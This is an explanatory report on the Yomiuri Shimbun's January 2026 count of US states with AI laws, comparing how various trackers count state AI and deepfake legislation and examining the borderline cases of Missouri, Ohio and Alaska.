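# The Yomiuri Shimbun's January 2026 Count of US States with AI Laws

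## What the Yomiuri Shimbun counted and reported

In January 2026 the Yomiuri Shimbun, a Japanese national newspaper, reported that every US state except Ohio and Alaska had enacted laws regulating the use or development of artificial intelligence (AI). It counted at least 13 states whose laws included penalties, and 30 that had enacted new AI laws since January 2025, when Donald Trump began his second term as president. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so most of the rules for AI companies and their users come from the states.

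The Yomiuri Shimbun reviewed state laws and combined the result with data from the Transparency Coalition, a Seattle nonprofit that campaigns for AI legislation and keeps lists of it. The newspaper also runs opinion polls. Asia News Network's *Over 90% of Japanese concerned about misinformation, disinformation on social media* (2025) reported one in which 91% of respondents feared that falsehoods on social media could influence elections. Unlike such a poll, the count of state laws has no respondents or margin of error, and its result depends on which statutes the reviewers accept as AI laws.

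The details of the count are second-hand. They come from *US State Laws Regulate AI, Criminalize Fake Images and Doctor Impersonation*, a post in which the Korean blogger kimjc00 summarised the article a day after it appeared. The English version of the post is a machine translation that scrambles dates by turning the two-digit year, 25, into the day of the month. It has Japan passing its AI law on "May 25th", but Kyodo News' *Japan's 1st law to promote safe AI use, development enacted* (2025) gives 28 May 2025. It has Trump signing an executive order against state AI laws on "December 25th", but the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Update* (2026) gives 11 December 2025. It also puts Trump's inauguration on "January 25, 2020". Corrected in the same way, that date becomes 20 January 2025, so the count of 30 states with new laws covers the twelve months that followed.

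The figure of 13 states with penalties is harder to correct. According to kimjc00's text, these states have "enacted criminal penalties for developers who violate the laws". A developer is a company that builds an AI system. But the one criminal law in the post, from Arkansas, punishes people who create or distribute obscene deepfakes (realistic images, video or audio, made or altered with AI, of things that never happened), and most of these people use software built by others. The Korean headline also contains the word for criminal punishment, so the word was probably not introduced by the machine translation into English. If there was an error, it may have occurred in the translation from Japanese to Korean. The safest reading is that at least 13 states impose some penalty for breaking an AI law.

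The state rules mainly concerned deepfakes. Besides Arkansas, the paper cited Montana, which bans deepfakes in election material from 60 days before the vote. Ten states forbid AI to pose as a doctor. Thirteen regulate what public bodies do with AI, such as drafting documents (the post does not connect these with the 13 that set penalties). Six regulate chatbots, including California, which requires companies to respond appropriately when a user mentions suicide.

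According to the translation, the six states "plan to regulate" chatbots, but most of them had probably done so already. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026), a chart from a Washington nonprofit, lists chatbot laws in five states, all from 2025: California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah. The Transparency Coalition (2025) named only four in a press release that October. It may have left out New Hampshire because it was listing laws that require safety protocols and disclosure notices. The ABA Journal's *State Regulation* describes the New Hampshire law as extending the offence of child endangerment to chatbots that encourage sexual conduct, drug use, self-harm or violence. The same article mentions a Texas law against using AI to encourage self-harm, which could be the Yomiuri's sixth. The three counts, made within about four months, could all be correct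 because they may cover different kinds of law.

### Why the states acted

The Yomiuri reported that the Trump administration wanted faster AI development and that no general federal regulation existed, so the states acted first because disinformation and chatbots that encouraged suicide had become social problems. The Transparency Coalition had given much the same explanation a year earlier. Its *Legislative update* (2025) from February describes state lawmakers as taking the lead "with Congress inactive on AI". That agreement is weak support, since the Coalition supplied part of the newspaper's data and may have supplied the framing as well. The National Law Review's article, which addresses companies confused by the new rules, is stronger evidence, and it also describes states as "rushing to regulate" in the absence of a federal AI law.

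The Future of Privacy Forum's chart does include one federal statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images, including deepfakes, published without the subject's consent. The shortage of federal rules helps explain why states were free to act, but it does less to explain what they chose to act on. Explaining those choices requires the other half of the paper's explanation, the suicides and the fake videos.

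Industry opposition also affected the total. The Yomiuri gave the example of New Mexico, where resistance from AI companies delayed a consumer protection bill in 2025. The bill was most likely HB 60, the New Mexico Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Transparency Coalition, the technology lobby and a budget shortfall together stopped an AI transparency bill in Washington State the same year. A count of enacted laws leaves out both bills, though both states are presumably among the 48 because of other statutes.

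### The Transparency Coalition

Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, two technology industry veterans, founded the Coalition. GeekWire's *Seattle tech leaders launch nonprofit to push for greater transparency* described it as a response to the lack of oversight of the data that companies use to train AI models. It has since taken up deepfakes, chatbots and child protection. According to its website, the Coalition consists of two legal entities. One is a research and education charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which allows such charities only limited lobbying. The other, the Transparency Coalition Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4) organization for advocacy and lobbying.

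The organisation therefore takes part in the events it counts. It promises guardrails "with real teeth" on its site, and in February 2025 its leaders were working with legislators on 11 bills in six states. *The Transparency Coalition.AI (TCAI)*, an entry in CalMatters' database of California politics, records nine appearances by the group between April 2025 and July 2026 at hearings on AI bills, whose subjects ranged from companion chatbots (systems that simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user) to digital replicas of people.

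The Coalition's data could still be accurate. It regularly works in committee rooms, so it has good reason to know which bills passed, and anybody can check a signed statute against the public record. The risk is in which laws it chooses to count. As an advocate of state legislation, it gains from a long list, which suggests momentum, so it may include borderline laws that a stricter compiler would leave out. Its tally of 73 laws in 27 states by late October 2025 is also not an independent check on the Yomiuri's count of 30 states, because the newspaper was using the Coalition's data.

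### From bill to binding law

A state AI law begins as a bill introduced by a member of the legislature. Committees hold hearings and amend it, both chambers vote on it (Nebraska has only one), and the governor signs or vetoes it. In most states a bill also becomes law if the governor doesn't act by the deadline, and legislators can override a veto with a large enough majority. For example, Assemblywoman Mia Bonta introduced California's AB 489, against AI systems that present themselves as health professionals, in February 2025, and the legislature sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom on 8 September, as LexisNexis' *State Legislatures Continue to Tackle AI Use in Healthcare* (2025) reported. The Future of Privacy Forum's chart lists it among the laws enacted that year.

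Legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislatures. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found 136 enactments among 1,136 AI bills, or about one in eight. The Yomiuri's window opened in January 2025, so it covered the regular sessions of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, which are held only in odd-numbered years. A count of new laws that began in January 2026 would have missed most of those four states' legislation.

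Enactment is the moment a bill becomes law. The effective date, when people must start to obey it, can come much later. JETRO, the Japanese government's trade promotion agency, prints the two dates side by side for four well-known laws:

| State law | Enacted | Effective date as listed |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, SB 226 | 27 March 2025 | 7 May 2025 |
| Texas, HB 149 | 22 June 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 25B-004 | 28 August 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
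| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |

Colorado's August 2025 statute mainly postponed the AI Act the state had passed in 2024, but on a list of new AI laws since January 2025 it can look like fresh regulation. Some other laws take effect even later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date of New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most powerful AI models, and parts of one California transparency law start only in 2028. The Yomiuri counted enactments, so its total of 48 states could include laws that were not yet in force.

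Penalties come in two main kinds. A criminal penalty requires a conviction, based on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and can include prison. A civil penalty is money owed to the state, usually after the attorney general has sued, and leaves no criminal record. Some statutes also include a private right of action, which lets the injured person sue the violator directly. A law can also extend existing penalties to new conduct. The Alabama Child Protection Act of 2024, as Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* summarises it, widens the definition of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to include computer-made images that are "virtually indistinguishable" from real ones, so the existing criminal penalties apply to them. Whether Alabama counts as a state "with penalties" depends on whether the count includes existing punishments or only new ones.

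Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state one, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing in a statute that states may not regulate a matter. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but left it out of the budget act of 4 July. A president's executive order cannot by itself invalidate a state statute, as Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) points out, though it can change enforcement priorities and discourage legislators from passing more laws. The December 2025 order, which called for lawsuits against states with burdensome AI rules, therefore left the 48 states' laws standing when the Yomiuri published its count a month later.

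### What a count of states measures

The 48 states with AI laws include both Democratic and Republican ones, so legislatures controlled by each party must have passed such laws, many of them after a Republican president had made clear that he opposed state regulation. A company that sells an AI product nationwide should therefore expect to find a relevant statute in almost every state.

The count does not measure how strict the laws are, because each qualifying state adds one to the total. Alabama would qualify on its CSAM statute alone, or on a second 2024 law, which prohibits deceptive AI-generated media meant to sway an election but exempts anyone who attaches a disclaimer. California has more than half a dozen laws in the Future of Privacy Forum's chart, covering chatbots, training data, health care and the most advanced models. Few states appear in the chart's demanding categories. Only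 California and New York are listed under frontier models, the most capable systems, and only Colorado under high-risk AI, which includes systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), published two days before the Yomiuri article, argues that the vast majority of the more than 1,000 state AI bills of 2025 were harmless. Its examples are study committees and liability for people who distribute AI-generated child pornography. This argument does not apply directly to the Yomiuri's count, which covered states with enacted laws rather than bills introduced. It also judges harm from the side of AI companies, and a new criminal offence matters a good deal to the person it exposes to prison. Still, the Yomiuri would count a state whose only AI law concerned AI-generated child pornography the same as California.

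The Yomiuri Shimbun did not measure whether the laws are enforced or what effect they have. A law that no prosecutor has used counts as much toward the total as one that has led to convictions. Finding out whether such laws reduce the number of deepfakes, or make chatbots safer for a suicidal teenager, would require court records and tests of the products themselves.

The Yomiuri's count was also close to its maximum from the start. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that by 1 July 2026, more than half the states had together enacted over 100 further AI laws in that year's sessions. Those laws could have raised the count by two at most.

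## How many AI laws the states enacted in 2025

The Yomiuri's figure of 30 states with new AI laws covers roughly the calendar year 2025. At least eight organisations counted state AI laws for all or part of that year, and their totals range from 6 to 219. Three of them also published the number of states, which they put at 27, 38 and 46.

*Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) gives both the highest and the lowest total. Winters and Weiland wrote it for the Consumer Federation of America, which opposed the moratorium on state AI laws and wanted to show that few of these laws burden companies. The high figure comes from a database that the Vanderbilt AI Law Lab compiles from legislative records, and the low one comes from a list by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

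The other totals fall in between. *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, gives a count for New York University's Center on Technology Policy. *The State of State AI*, by Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), gives one for the Future of Privacy Forum. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* updates the firm's November total of 136 laws to the end of the year. Built In, a technology news site, reports the figure from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' association. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports one from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

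| Count | Up to | Laws | States | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt AI Law Lab, via Winters and Weiland | 11 August 2025 | 219 | – | All AI bills |
| NYU, via Brennen | End of 2025 | 159 | 46 | AI laws of many kinds; 37 data-centre laws listed separately |
| MultiState | End of 2025 | 144 | – | Anything "AI-related", including task forces and budget items |
| NCSL, via Built In | Mid-2025 | over 100 | 38 | AI measures in general |
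| Transparency Coalition | Late October 2025 | 73 | 27 | AI-related bills, from chatbots to children's screen use |
| Brookings, via PYMNTS | End of June 2025 | 22 | – | A smaller pool of 260 bills |
| Future of Privacy Forum, via Gluck and colleagues | October 2025 | 20 | – | Bills that affect private companies; 9 still unsigned |
| IAPP, via Winters and Weiland | July 2025 | 6 | – | Laws that apply to private organisations across industries |

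### What counts as an AI law

The counts differ partly because the trackers define AI differently. MultiState includes self-driving cars and facial recognition, so it counts a Connecticut law on testing autonomous vehicles. It also counts a New York law against helping landlords coordinate rents, which covers any software or "algorithmic device" used for that purpose. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker 2025*, a law firm's list, includes an Illinois statute titled "School Code-ASL Implementation". WashU Law's *All AI Regulations by State*, a university list, includes Alabama's general data protection act. NYU's center puts data centres in a separate category, and its total for 2025 would be 196 if it included them.

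A larger part comes from laws that concern AI but require nothing of the companies that build or sell it. Of the 144 laws in MultiState's year-end breakdown, 27 impose no duties on anybody; some set up study groups, for example. Another 22 bind only public bodies, like the California law that requires police to disclose when AI helped write a report. The biggest group, 67 laws, restricts deepfakes, mostly by forbidding or punishing what people do with an AI tool. The remaining 28 impose duties on private developers or deployers (businesses that use AI systems in their own work).

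Those 28 are close to the Future of Privacy Forum's 20, and the two organisations used similar criteria. Gluck and colleagues wanted bills that create compliance work for companies, so they left out updates to criminal statutes, bills that mention AI only in passing, and all bills on subjects such as elections, housing and public education. They kept bills on government use of AI that would affect a private vendor.

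They applied the rule somewhat inconsistently. Their introduction excludes bills that establish task forces, but 7.5% of the bills in their chart of categories are labeled "Task Force". In one place they describe most of the enacted bills as dealing with government use or state investment, and in another they say that all twenty set direct obligations for industry. Nine of the twenty were still waiting for a governor's decision in October, so 11 had been signed on the day of publication.

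The Future of Privacy Forum later listed 27 state AI laws from 2023 through 2025, in 14 states. By its criteria, at most 14 states enacted an AI law in 2025, fewer than half of the 30 the Yomiuri counted.

The IAPP uses still stricter criteria, counting only laws that apply to private organisations and are general in scope. This excludes a statute on AI in nursing, for example. The IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) lists eight signed laws from all years, including Colorado's AI Act of 2024.

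Vanderbilt's count of 219 is harder to explain. Its database holds 1,065 bills, slightly fewer than MultiState's 1,208, but about one in five became law, compared with one in eight of MultiState's. Winters and Weiland say the database "includes everything", which would explain a large number of bills but not a higher share becoming law. One guess is that budget bills with a line about AI account for part of the difference, since legislatures nearly always pass a budget. Checking this would require comparing the two lists.

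### Cut-off dates and double counting

Vanderbilt's count also stopped on 11 August, before two of the busiest states had finished signing AI bills. Winters and Weiland ranked California 12th and Illinois 34th by number signed, and found that 62% of the new laws came from states that Trump had won in 2024. But Steptoe dates two Illinois laws to 15 August, four days after the cut-off, and several Californian ones to October. An August count makes AI regulation look more Republican than an October one. In Gluck and colleagues' data, Republicans had introduced nearly 75% of the enacted bills before California's autumn signings, and about 41% afterwards.

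Three organisations counted laws up to the middle of 2025, so their cut-off dates can't explain any differences between them. Brennen puts NYU's total on 1 July 2025 at 121 laws in 39 states, which is close to NCSL's count of more than 100 laws in 38 states. Brookings counted only 22 laws for the same six months. It started from a much smaller pool of 260 bills, while NCSL's Chelsea Canada spoke of roughly 1,000 for the year at a conference that PYMNTS covered. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* found bills in 47 states, so the pool was small in every region rather than missing a few states altogether.

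It also seems to have gaps. PYMNTS reported that none of the included bills on AI-generated CSAM had passed, but WashU Law shows that Arkansas had such a law in force by 21 July. The agreement between NYU and NCSL is better evidence of how many states had acted by the summer.

Late signings changed the totals only slightly. Seven states were still in session when MultiState published its count of 136 laws on 21 November, and the firm added eight more by the end of the year. One was New York's RAISE Act, which became law on 19 December according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). The summary of NYU's report describes Trump's executive order against state AI laws as considered but not issued, so Brennen and colleagues must have written that passage before 11 December. Yet Brennen still gave 159 as the full-year total the following July. Either the center had already included the RAISE Act,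 which the legislature had passed months before, or it never updated the number. The count of states is the same either way, because New York had other new AI laws.

Even a single organisation's count depends on what it treats as one law. New York often introduces the same bill in both chambers, and MultiState counts the pair as two bills introduced but one law enacted. Its 2025 list includes two Virginia laws from 2024, because Virginia's session began that year, and a Utah act that extends an earlier AI law to July 2027. The number of laws MultiState assigns to a category also varies between its reports. *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* reported 68 deepfake laws, the November analysis 65 and the year-end analysis 67.

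Trends are best measured with counts from a single source. MultiState counted 99 laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025, an increase of almost half. Built In reports that the software trade group BSA counted 113 for 2024. Comparing that figure with the Transparency Coalition's 73 for 2025 would misleadingly suggest that the number of state laws enacted fell by a third.

### Four laws on five lists

Four of the 2025 laws illustrate what the states enacted. Arkansas's HB 1877 extends the state's statutes on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, and both WashU Law and Orrick's *US AI Law Tracker* (2026) list it. Mississippi's SB 2426 provides for a task force to study AI. California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots. An Illinois law requires community colleges to employ human instructors instead of AI systems.

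The table gives the result for each list's rule, leaving cut-off dates aside.

| 2025 law | MultiState | NYU | NCSL | Transparency Coalition | Gluck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas: CSAM amendment | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Mississippi: study task force | Yes | Probably | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| California: companion chatbots | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
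| Illinois: human instructors | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | No |

MultiState names the Mississippi and California laws in its analysis, and the other two fit its definition. Gluck and colleagues exclude criminal statutes, task forces and public education, which leaves only the chatbot law of the four.

The NYU column is partly inference. Brennen lists companion chatbots and nonconsensual intimate images among the subjects of AI laws, and Brennen and colleagues include rules on how state governments use AI. Neither mentions study groups. But MultiState's total of 144 includes 27 laws without mandates, and NYU probably counted some of these too, since it would have had trouble reaching 159 without them.

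There is better evidence for NCSL, because students in Florida sorted its 2025 bills by theme. *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida Public Utility Center, lists 223 bills on public-sector governance, a category that would fit a rule for community colleges, since 46 of those bills were about education. It lists only 64 bills on biometrics and deepfakes and 72 on child safety, while MultiState counted 301 deepfake bills in the same year. The Florida data were preliminary, but a gap that wide suggests that NCSL's list leaves out most deepfake bills, probably including the Arkansas amendment. NCSL's mid-year figure would not have included the California law in any case, since Governor Newsom signed it in October.

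The choice of rule affects the number of states even more directly than the number of laws. If each of these four laws were its state's only AI law of the year, MultiState would count four states, the Transparency Coalition perhaps two, the Future of Privacy Forum one, and the IAPP none, because the IAPP does not list California's chatbot law. In fact, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) does include Arkansas, because of a different law that makes the person who supplies the input to a generative AI tool the owner of its output.

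### Why 30 states and not 46

Between 1 July and the end of 2025, NYU's total rose by 38 laws but only seven states. The states included in a count of 46 but not in a count of 30 must mostly be those with one or two new laws, often minor ones, and the counting rules differ most on minor laws.

The Transparency Coalition appears to be selective about which laws it counts. It counted 73, fewer than half of NYU's 159, although a long list would serve its interests. Deepfake laws probably account for much of the difference. The Coalition reported new deepfake laws in fifteen states and described them as dealing with financial fraud, intellectual property theft and criminal harassment. MultiState found that most of the year's deepfake laws target sexual deepfakes, and it counted nearly as many deepfake laws as the Coalition counted AI laws on all subjects. The Coalition must therefore have left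 out many deepfake laws, most likely amendments to CSAM statutes like the one in Arkansas.

Its list is shorter than the others but includes laws from five states on AI products for children, a subject the Coalition links to worries about social media and smartphone overuse. NYU's center has a separate category for children's online safety and may have put some of these laws there.

The difference in dates matters less than the choice of laws. NYU had already counted 39 states by 1 July, nearly four months before the Coalition stopped counting at 27. The choice of laws therefore explains at least 12 of the 19 states separating the Coalition's 27 from NYU's 46. The other seven joined NYU's list in the second half of the year, and some of them may have passed their first AI law of 2025 after the Coalition stopped counting.

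The Yomiuri's count of 30 states is much closer to the Coalition's figure, as expected, because the newspaper used the Coalition's data. Its count covered about eleven more weeks, through mid-January 2026, and its own review of state laws could have found a state or two that the Coalition missed. Together, these differences could easily account for the three additional states. But kimjc00's summary does not name the 30 states, so only the totals can be compared.

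If the figure of 30 does come from the Coalition's selection, the Yomiuri's two main figures are probably based on different counting rules. It is hard to reach 48 states without counting minor laws and criminal amendments, which the Coalition's 2025 list seems to omit. By NYU's count, only four states passed no AI law in 2025, but a reader who subtracts 30 from 48 would conclude that 18 states had AI laws and passed no new ones in the year after Trump's inauguration. It would have been safer for the Yomiuri to write "at least 30."

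In NYU's report, Brennen and colleagues counted 345 technology laws in 48 states in 2025, covering eight subjects, including cryptocurrency, privacy and digital taxes. This figure of 48 is unrelated to the Yomiuri's.

### The figures for 2026

NYU's center publishes its annual summary in December, and its latest figures for 2026 run to 1 July. By then, Brennen reports, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws, somewhat behind the previous year's pace. States had also passed 28 laws on data centres. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law, including California, were still in session.

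On 1 December 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) released a report on that year's state AI legislation. CCIA represents communications and technology firms, many of which would have to comply with the laws the report describes. It argues for a single national approach, and the previous edition of the report, *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers bills that CCIA had opposed. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) announces the new edition but doesn't give a total of enacted laws. It reports that nearly every state with a 2026 session introduced AI legislation, and warns of "increasingly fragmented requirements" for companies. Most bills never become law, so the number introduced is a poor measure of fragmentation.

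The CCIA announcement does help with the number of states. According to Jones, California enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas in 2026. Adding California to Brennen's 29 states gives at least 30 with new AI laws that year, under NYU's broad definition.

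## Which states had no AI law

Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that runs an online encyclopedia of American politics, counts only deepfake laws, but its total is one short of the Yomiuri's. Its 2026 article *15 Deepfake Bills Enacted So Far This Year* reports that 47 states have adopted such laws since 2019, the same number as in 2025. The exceptions are Missouri and the Yomiuri's two exceptions, Alaska and Ohio.

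Nearly every state could therefore have qualified for the Yomiuri's list through a deepfake law alone, though many had passed one only recently. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) reports that the number of states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 between January and July 2025. The Yomiuri would probably have found fewer states with AI laws in January 2025. Laws on political deepfakes are less common. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in Ohio* (2026) lists 29 states with such laws as of March 2026, compared with 46 for sexually explicit deepfakes.

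### Missouri

It is unclear which Missouri law the Yomiuri counted. kimjc00 does not mention one, and Missouri is missing from WashU Law's list of AI statutes. That list is weak evidence, though, because in November 2026 it also lacked Iowa, which has a deepfake law by Ballotpedia's count, and Alaska, which had enacted an AI law in June.

Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026), a page on a website that tracks AI law, reports that the state had no comprehensive AI statute in mid-2026. Its table of enacted measures lists only the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a general consumer protection statute that the attorney general could use against misleading chatbots or false claims about an AI product. The Yomiuri probably did not count this act, because every state, including Ohio and Alaska, has a consumer protection law, and counting such laws would have produced a total of 50.

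A more likely candidate is an older criminal law on sexual images, if its wording is broad enough to cover computer-made images without naming AI. The reviewers may also have mistaken a bill for a law. Missouri senators had introduced an AI bill, SB 1012, on 1 December 2025, about six weeks before the Yomiuri article. A later version, the Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012*, contained an "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" and new sections on AI for the chapters of state law on campaign finance and pornography.

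Missouri's legislature considered many such proposals in 2026. KCUR's *A Missouri bill named for Taylor Swift targets deepfakes* (2026) described one that would have let Missourians sue anyone who published an AI-generated sexual image of them without their written consent. SB 1012 got furthest, passing the Senate on 6 May, but a House committee heard it six days later and voted "Do Not Pass", according to FastDemocracy's log of the bill, *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence* (2025). Ungovr attributes the failure of the state's broader AI bills to pressure from the Trump administration and fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal rural broadband funding.

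The legislature did pass one AI provision, as part of HB 2372, a long health care bill it approved on 15 May. The provision bans advertising AI systems as able to provide therapy or diagnose mental illness. When Ungovr described the bill, it was awaiting the governor's signature and was due to take effect on 28 August. The bill passed four months after the Yomiuri's count, so it can't explain the newspaper's figure.

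### Ohio

Ohio did have a short AI law in January 2026. Section 3301.24 of the Ohio Revised Code, *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025), took effect on 30 September 2025 as part of HB 96, the state budget act. It gave the education department until the end of 2025 to write a model policy on the use of AI in schools. Every school district, community school (Ohio's term for a charter school) and STEM school had until 1 July 2026 to adopt the department's policy or one of its own.

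Recording Law's *Ohio AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* calls Ohio the first state to require AI policies in all public schools. The budget act that contains this requirement also set up a pilot programme of five $100,000 grants a year to help community colleges teach AI. Ohio also has rules for AI in state agencies, but these are administrative policy rather than legislation, so they would not belong in a count of statutes.

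Whether the schools provision is an AI law depends on the definition. It fits MultiState's criteria because it names AI and imposes a duty on public bodies. Gluck and colleagues would exclude it because it concerns public education. The provision is also mild, since it requires schools to have rules on AI but lets them decide most of the content.

Ohio had a good claim to inclusion because the Yomiuri counted rules on how public bodies use AI, and public schools are public bodies. The reviewers may have thought the provision too minor, or they may have missed it, since a search of bill titles would not find a few lines on AI in a budget act.

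Ohio also had no law against using AI to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission in order to sell a product or produce intimate images, although *US States Move Forward With AI Laws*, an article in The Batch, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes such a ban as in effect since late March. Ballotpedia found no deepfake statute in Ohio as of 23 March 2026, and Recording Law's *Ohio Deepfake Laws* (2026) still found none in June.

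The description fits HB 185, a bill on deepfakes and the use of a person's identity. Plural Policy's *HB 185* (2025) shows no votes on the bill and lists its last action as a referral to a House committee on 26 March 2025. The Batch may have mistaken the referral date for the date the law took effect. A reviewer could have made a similar mistake with a Missouri bill.

Part of the ban already exists in an older law. Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 185*, an analysis by the legislature's research staff, explains that Ohio forbids the unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, voice or likeness if that name, voice or likeness has commercial value. HB 185 would remove both commercial conditions and extend the law to facsimiles. The older law protects celebrities from some unauthorised advertisements but does little for a private person whose face appears in a sexual deepfake.

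Another bill, SB 163, has come closer to passing. It would require generative AI systems to put a distinctive watermark on the images and videos they produce (Fleeson and Keller, *S.B. 163 Bill Analysis*, 2026). According to Recording Law's March 2026 account, it would also set prison terms of up to 36 months for creating or distributing AI-generated obscene material that depicts a minor, whether or not the minor is real. Governor Mike DeWine called for a law against such material in his 2026 State of the State address. The Senate passed SB 163 on 20 May and the House took it up six days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Regards AI images, simulated child porn, replica identity fraud* (2025).

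The bill had still not become law in November. Trau (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, that Ohio had "no substantial" AI regulations and that legislators were unlikely to pass any by their December deadline. The phrase "no substantial" is consistent with Ohio having the schools provision.

### Alaska

The Yomiuri was right about Alaska if an AI law has to name AI or AI-made content. The closest law Alaska had in January 2026 was its ban on possessing CSAM. Alaska Legislature's *CS for House Bill No. 47(JUD) am* (2026) reproduces the existing offence alongside the proposed changes. The offence already covered pictures in which part of an actual child had been manipulated so that the child appeared to engage in sexual conduct. An edited photograph of a real child could therefore be illegal, but the offence probably did not cover a wholly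 synthetic image. Representative Sarah Vance, a Republican from Homer, introduced HB 47 to close that gap.

Her bill made it a felony to possess or distribute "generated obscene child sexual abuse material", whether or not the image involved an actual child. Prosecutors would have to show that the material was obscene, meaning that it appealed to prurient interest by community standards, depicted sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacked serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

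The Alaska House greatly expanded HB 47 before passing it unanimously on 27 February 2026. KTOO's *Alaska House passes bill limiting AI sexual imagery* (2026) describes amendments against synthetic sexual images of real adults and against using deepfakes to harass or threaten people. Another amendment would have made AI companies liable for $1 million each time someone used their systems to create CSAM. The House also added restrictions on children's use of social media, including a default curfew of 10:30 p.m. Representative Dan Saddler, a Republican from Eagle River, warned that these restrictions could hold up the rest of the bill in the Senate.

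The outcome was the one Saddler had worried about. According to Recording Law's *Alaska Deepfake Laws* (2026), HB 47 was still in Senate committees when the regular session ended on 20 May. Its central provision survived in HB 239, originally a bill on sentences for fatal hit-and-run crashes. The Senate turned HB 239 into a large crime package with parts of nine other bills, including SB 247, Senator Jesse Kiehl's proposal on AI-generated CSAM. KTOO reported that the Senate passed the package 20–0 and that the House agreed 39–1 on the last day of the session. Moments later, the governor's legislative director texted a legislator that his office would find "significant legal problems" with it.

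HB 239 became law without Governor Mike Dunleavy's signature on 18 June 2026, the last day he could sign or veto it. Sabbatini (2026), in *Governor vetoes nine bills*, reported this the same day, and KYUK's *Dozens of Alaska bills meet their fate at Gov. Dunleavy’s desk* (2026) confirmed it a week later. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, lists the same date. Claims that Alaska has no deepfake law are now out of date, at least if the term includes laws on AI-generated CSAM, as it does for Ballotpedia.

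The new law does not cover deepfakes of adults. HB 47 included provisions on them, but the bill failed. Adults in Alaska who find sexual deepfakes of themselves online still have to rely mainly on the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. Two bills on election deepfakes, SB 2 and SB 33, never reached a floor vote, and SB 64 lost its provision on the subject.

### The count under three definitions

A narrow definition of a state AI law includes only statutes that impose duties on private companies that build or use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's list for 2023 through 2025, which uses roughly this rule, includes laws from 14 states. A middle definition adds laws that restrict what anyone may do with AI, such as making sexual deepfakes. All 47 states on Ballotpedia's list qualify under this definition. A broad definition includes every statute that mentions AI or AI-made content, even if it binds only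 public bodies, which adds Ohio.

The totals for December 2026 depend on Missouri's HB 2372, which would have become law unless the governor vetoed it.

| Definition | January 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: duties for private companies | 14 | At least 14, probably more |
| Middle: also limits on what anyone may do with AI | 47, without Alaska, Missouri and Ohio | 48 without Missouri and Ohio, or 49 with HB 2372 |
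| Broad: any statute that names AI | 48, without Alaska and Missouri | 49 without Missouri, or 50 with HB 2372 |

The narrow total has probably grown, because WashU Law's list now includes chatbot laws in Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington. The Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 chart listed none of the four under chatbots, though some may already have been among its 14 states for other reasons. Missouri would also count if HB 2372 became law, because the bill's ban on advertising AI as a therapist is a rule for companies.

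The Yomiuri's count of 48 equals the broad total for January, but the newspaper included Missouri and left out Ohio. If it found an older Missouri statute that mentions computer-generated images, the correct broad total for January was 49, and Alaska was the only state without an AI law.

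## What the deepfake laws say

Ballotpedia counted 174 state deepfake laws enacted from 2019 to 10 July 2025, 82% of them in 2024 or 2025. States enacted 64 in 2025. States where Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers passed 37 of these, states under full Democratic control passed 15, and states with divided government passed 12. Of the 64 laws, 42 dealt with sexual material and 8 with political communications.

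The number of states with laws on political deepfakes rose from 21 to 28 in the first half of 2025. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* also gives 28 as of 9 January 2026. Alaska's June 2026 law on AI-generated child sexual abuse material should have raised the number of states with laws on sexual deepfakes from 46 to 47.

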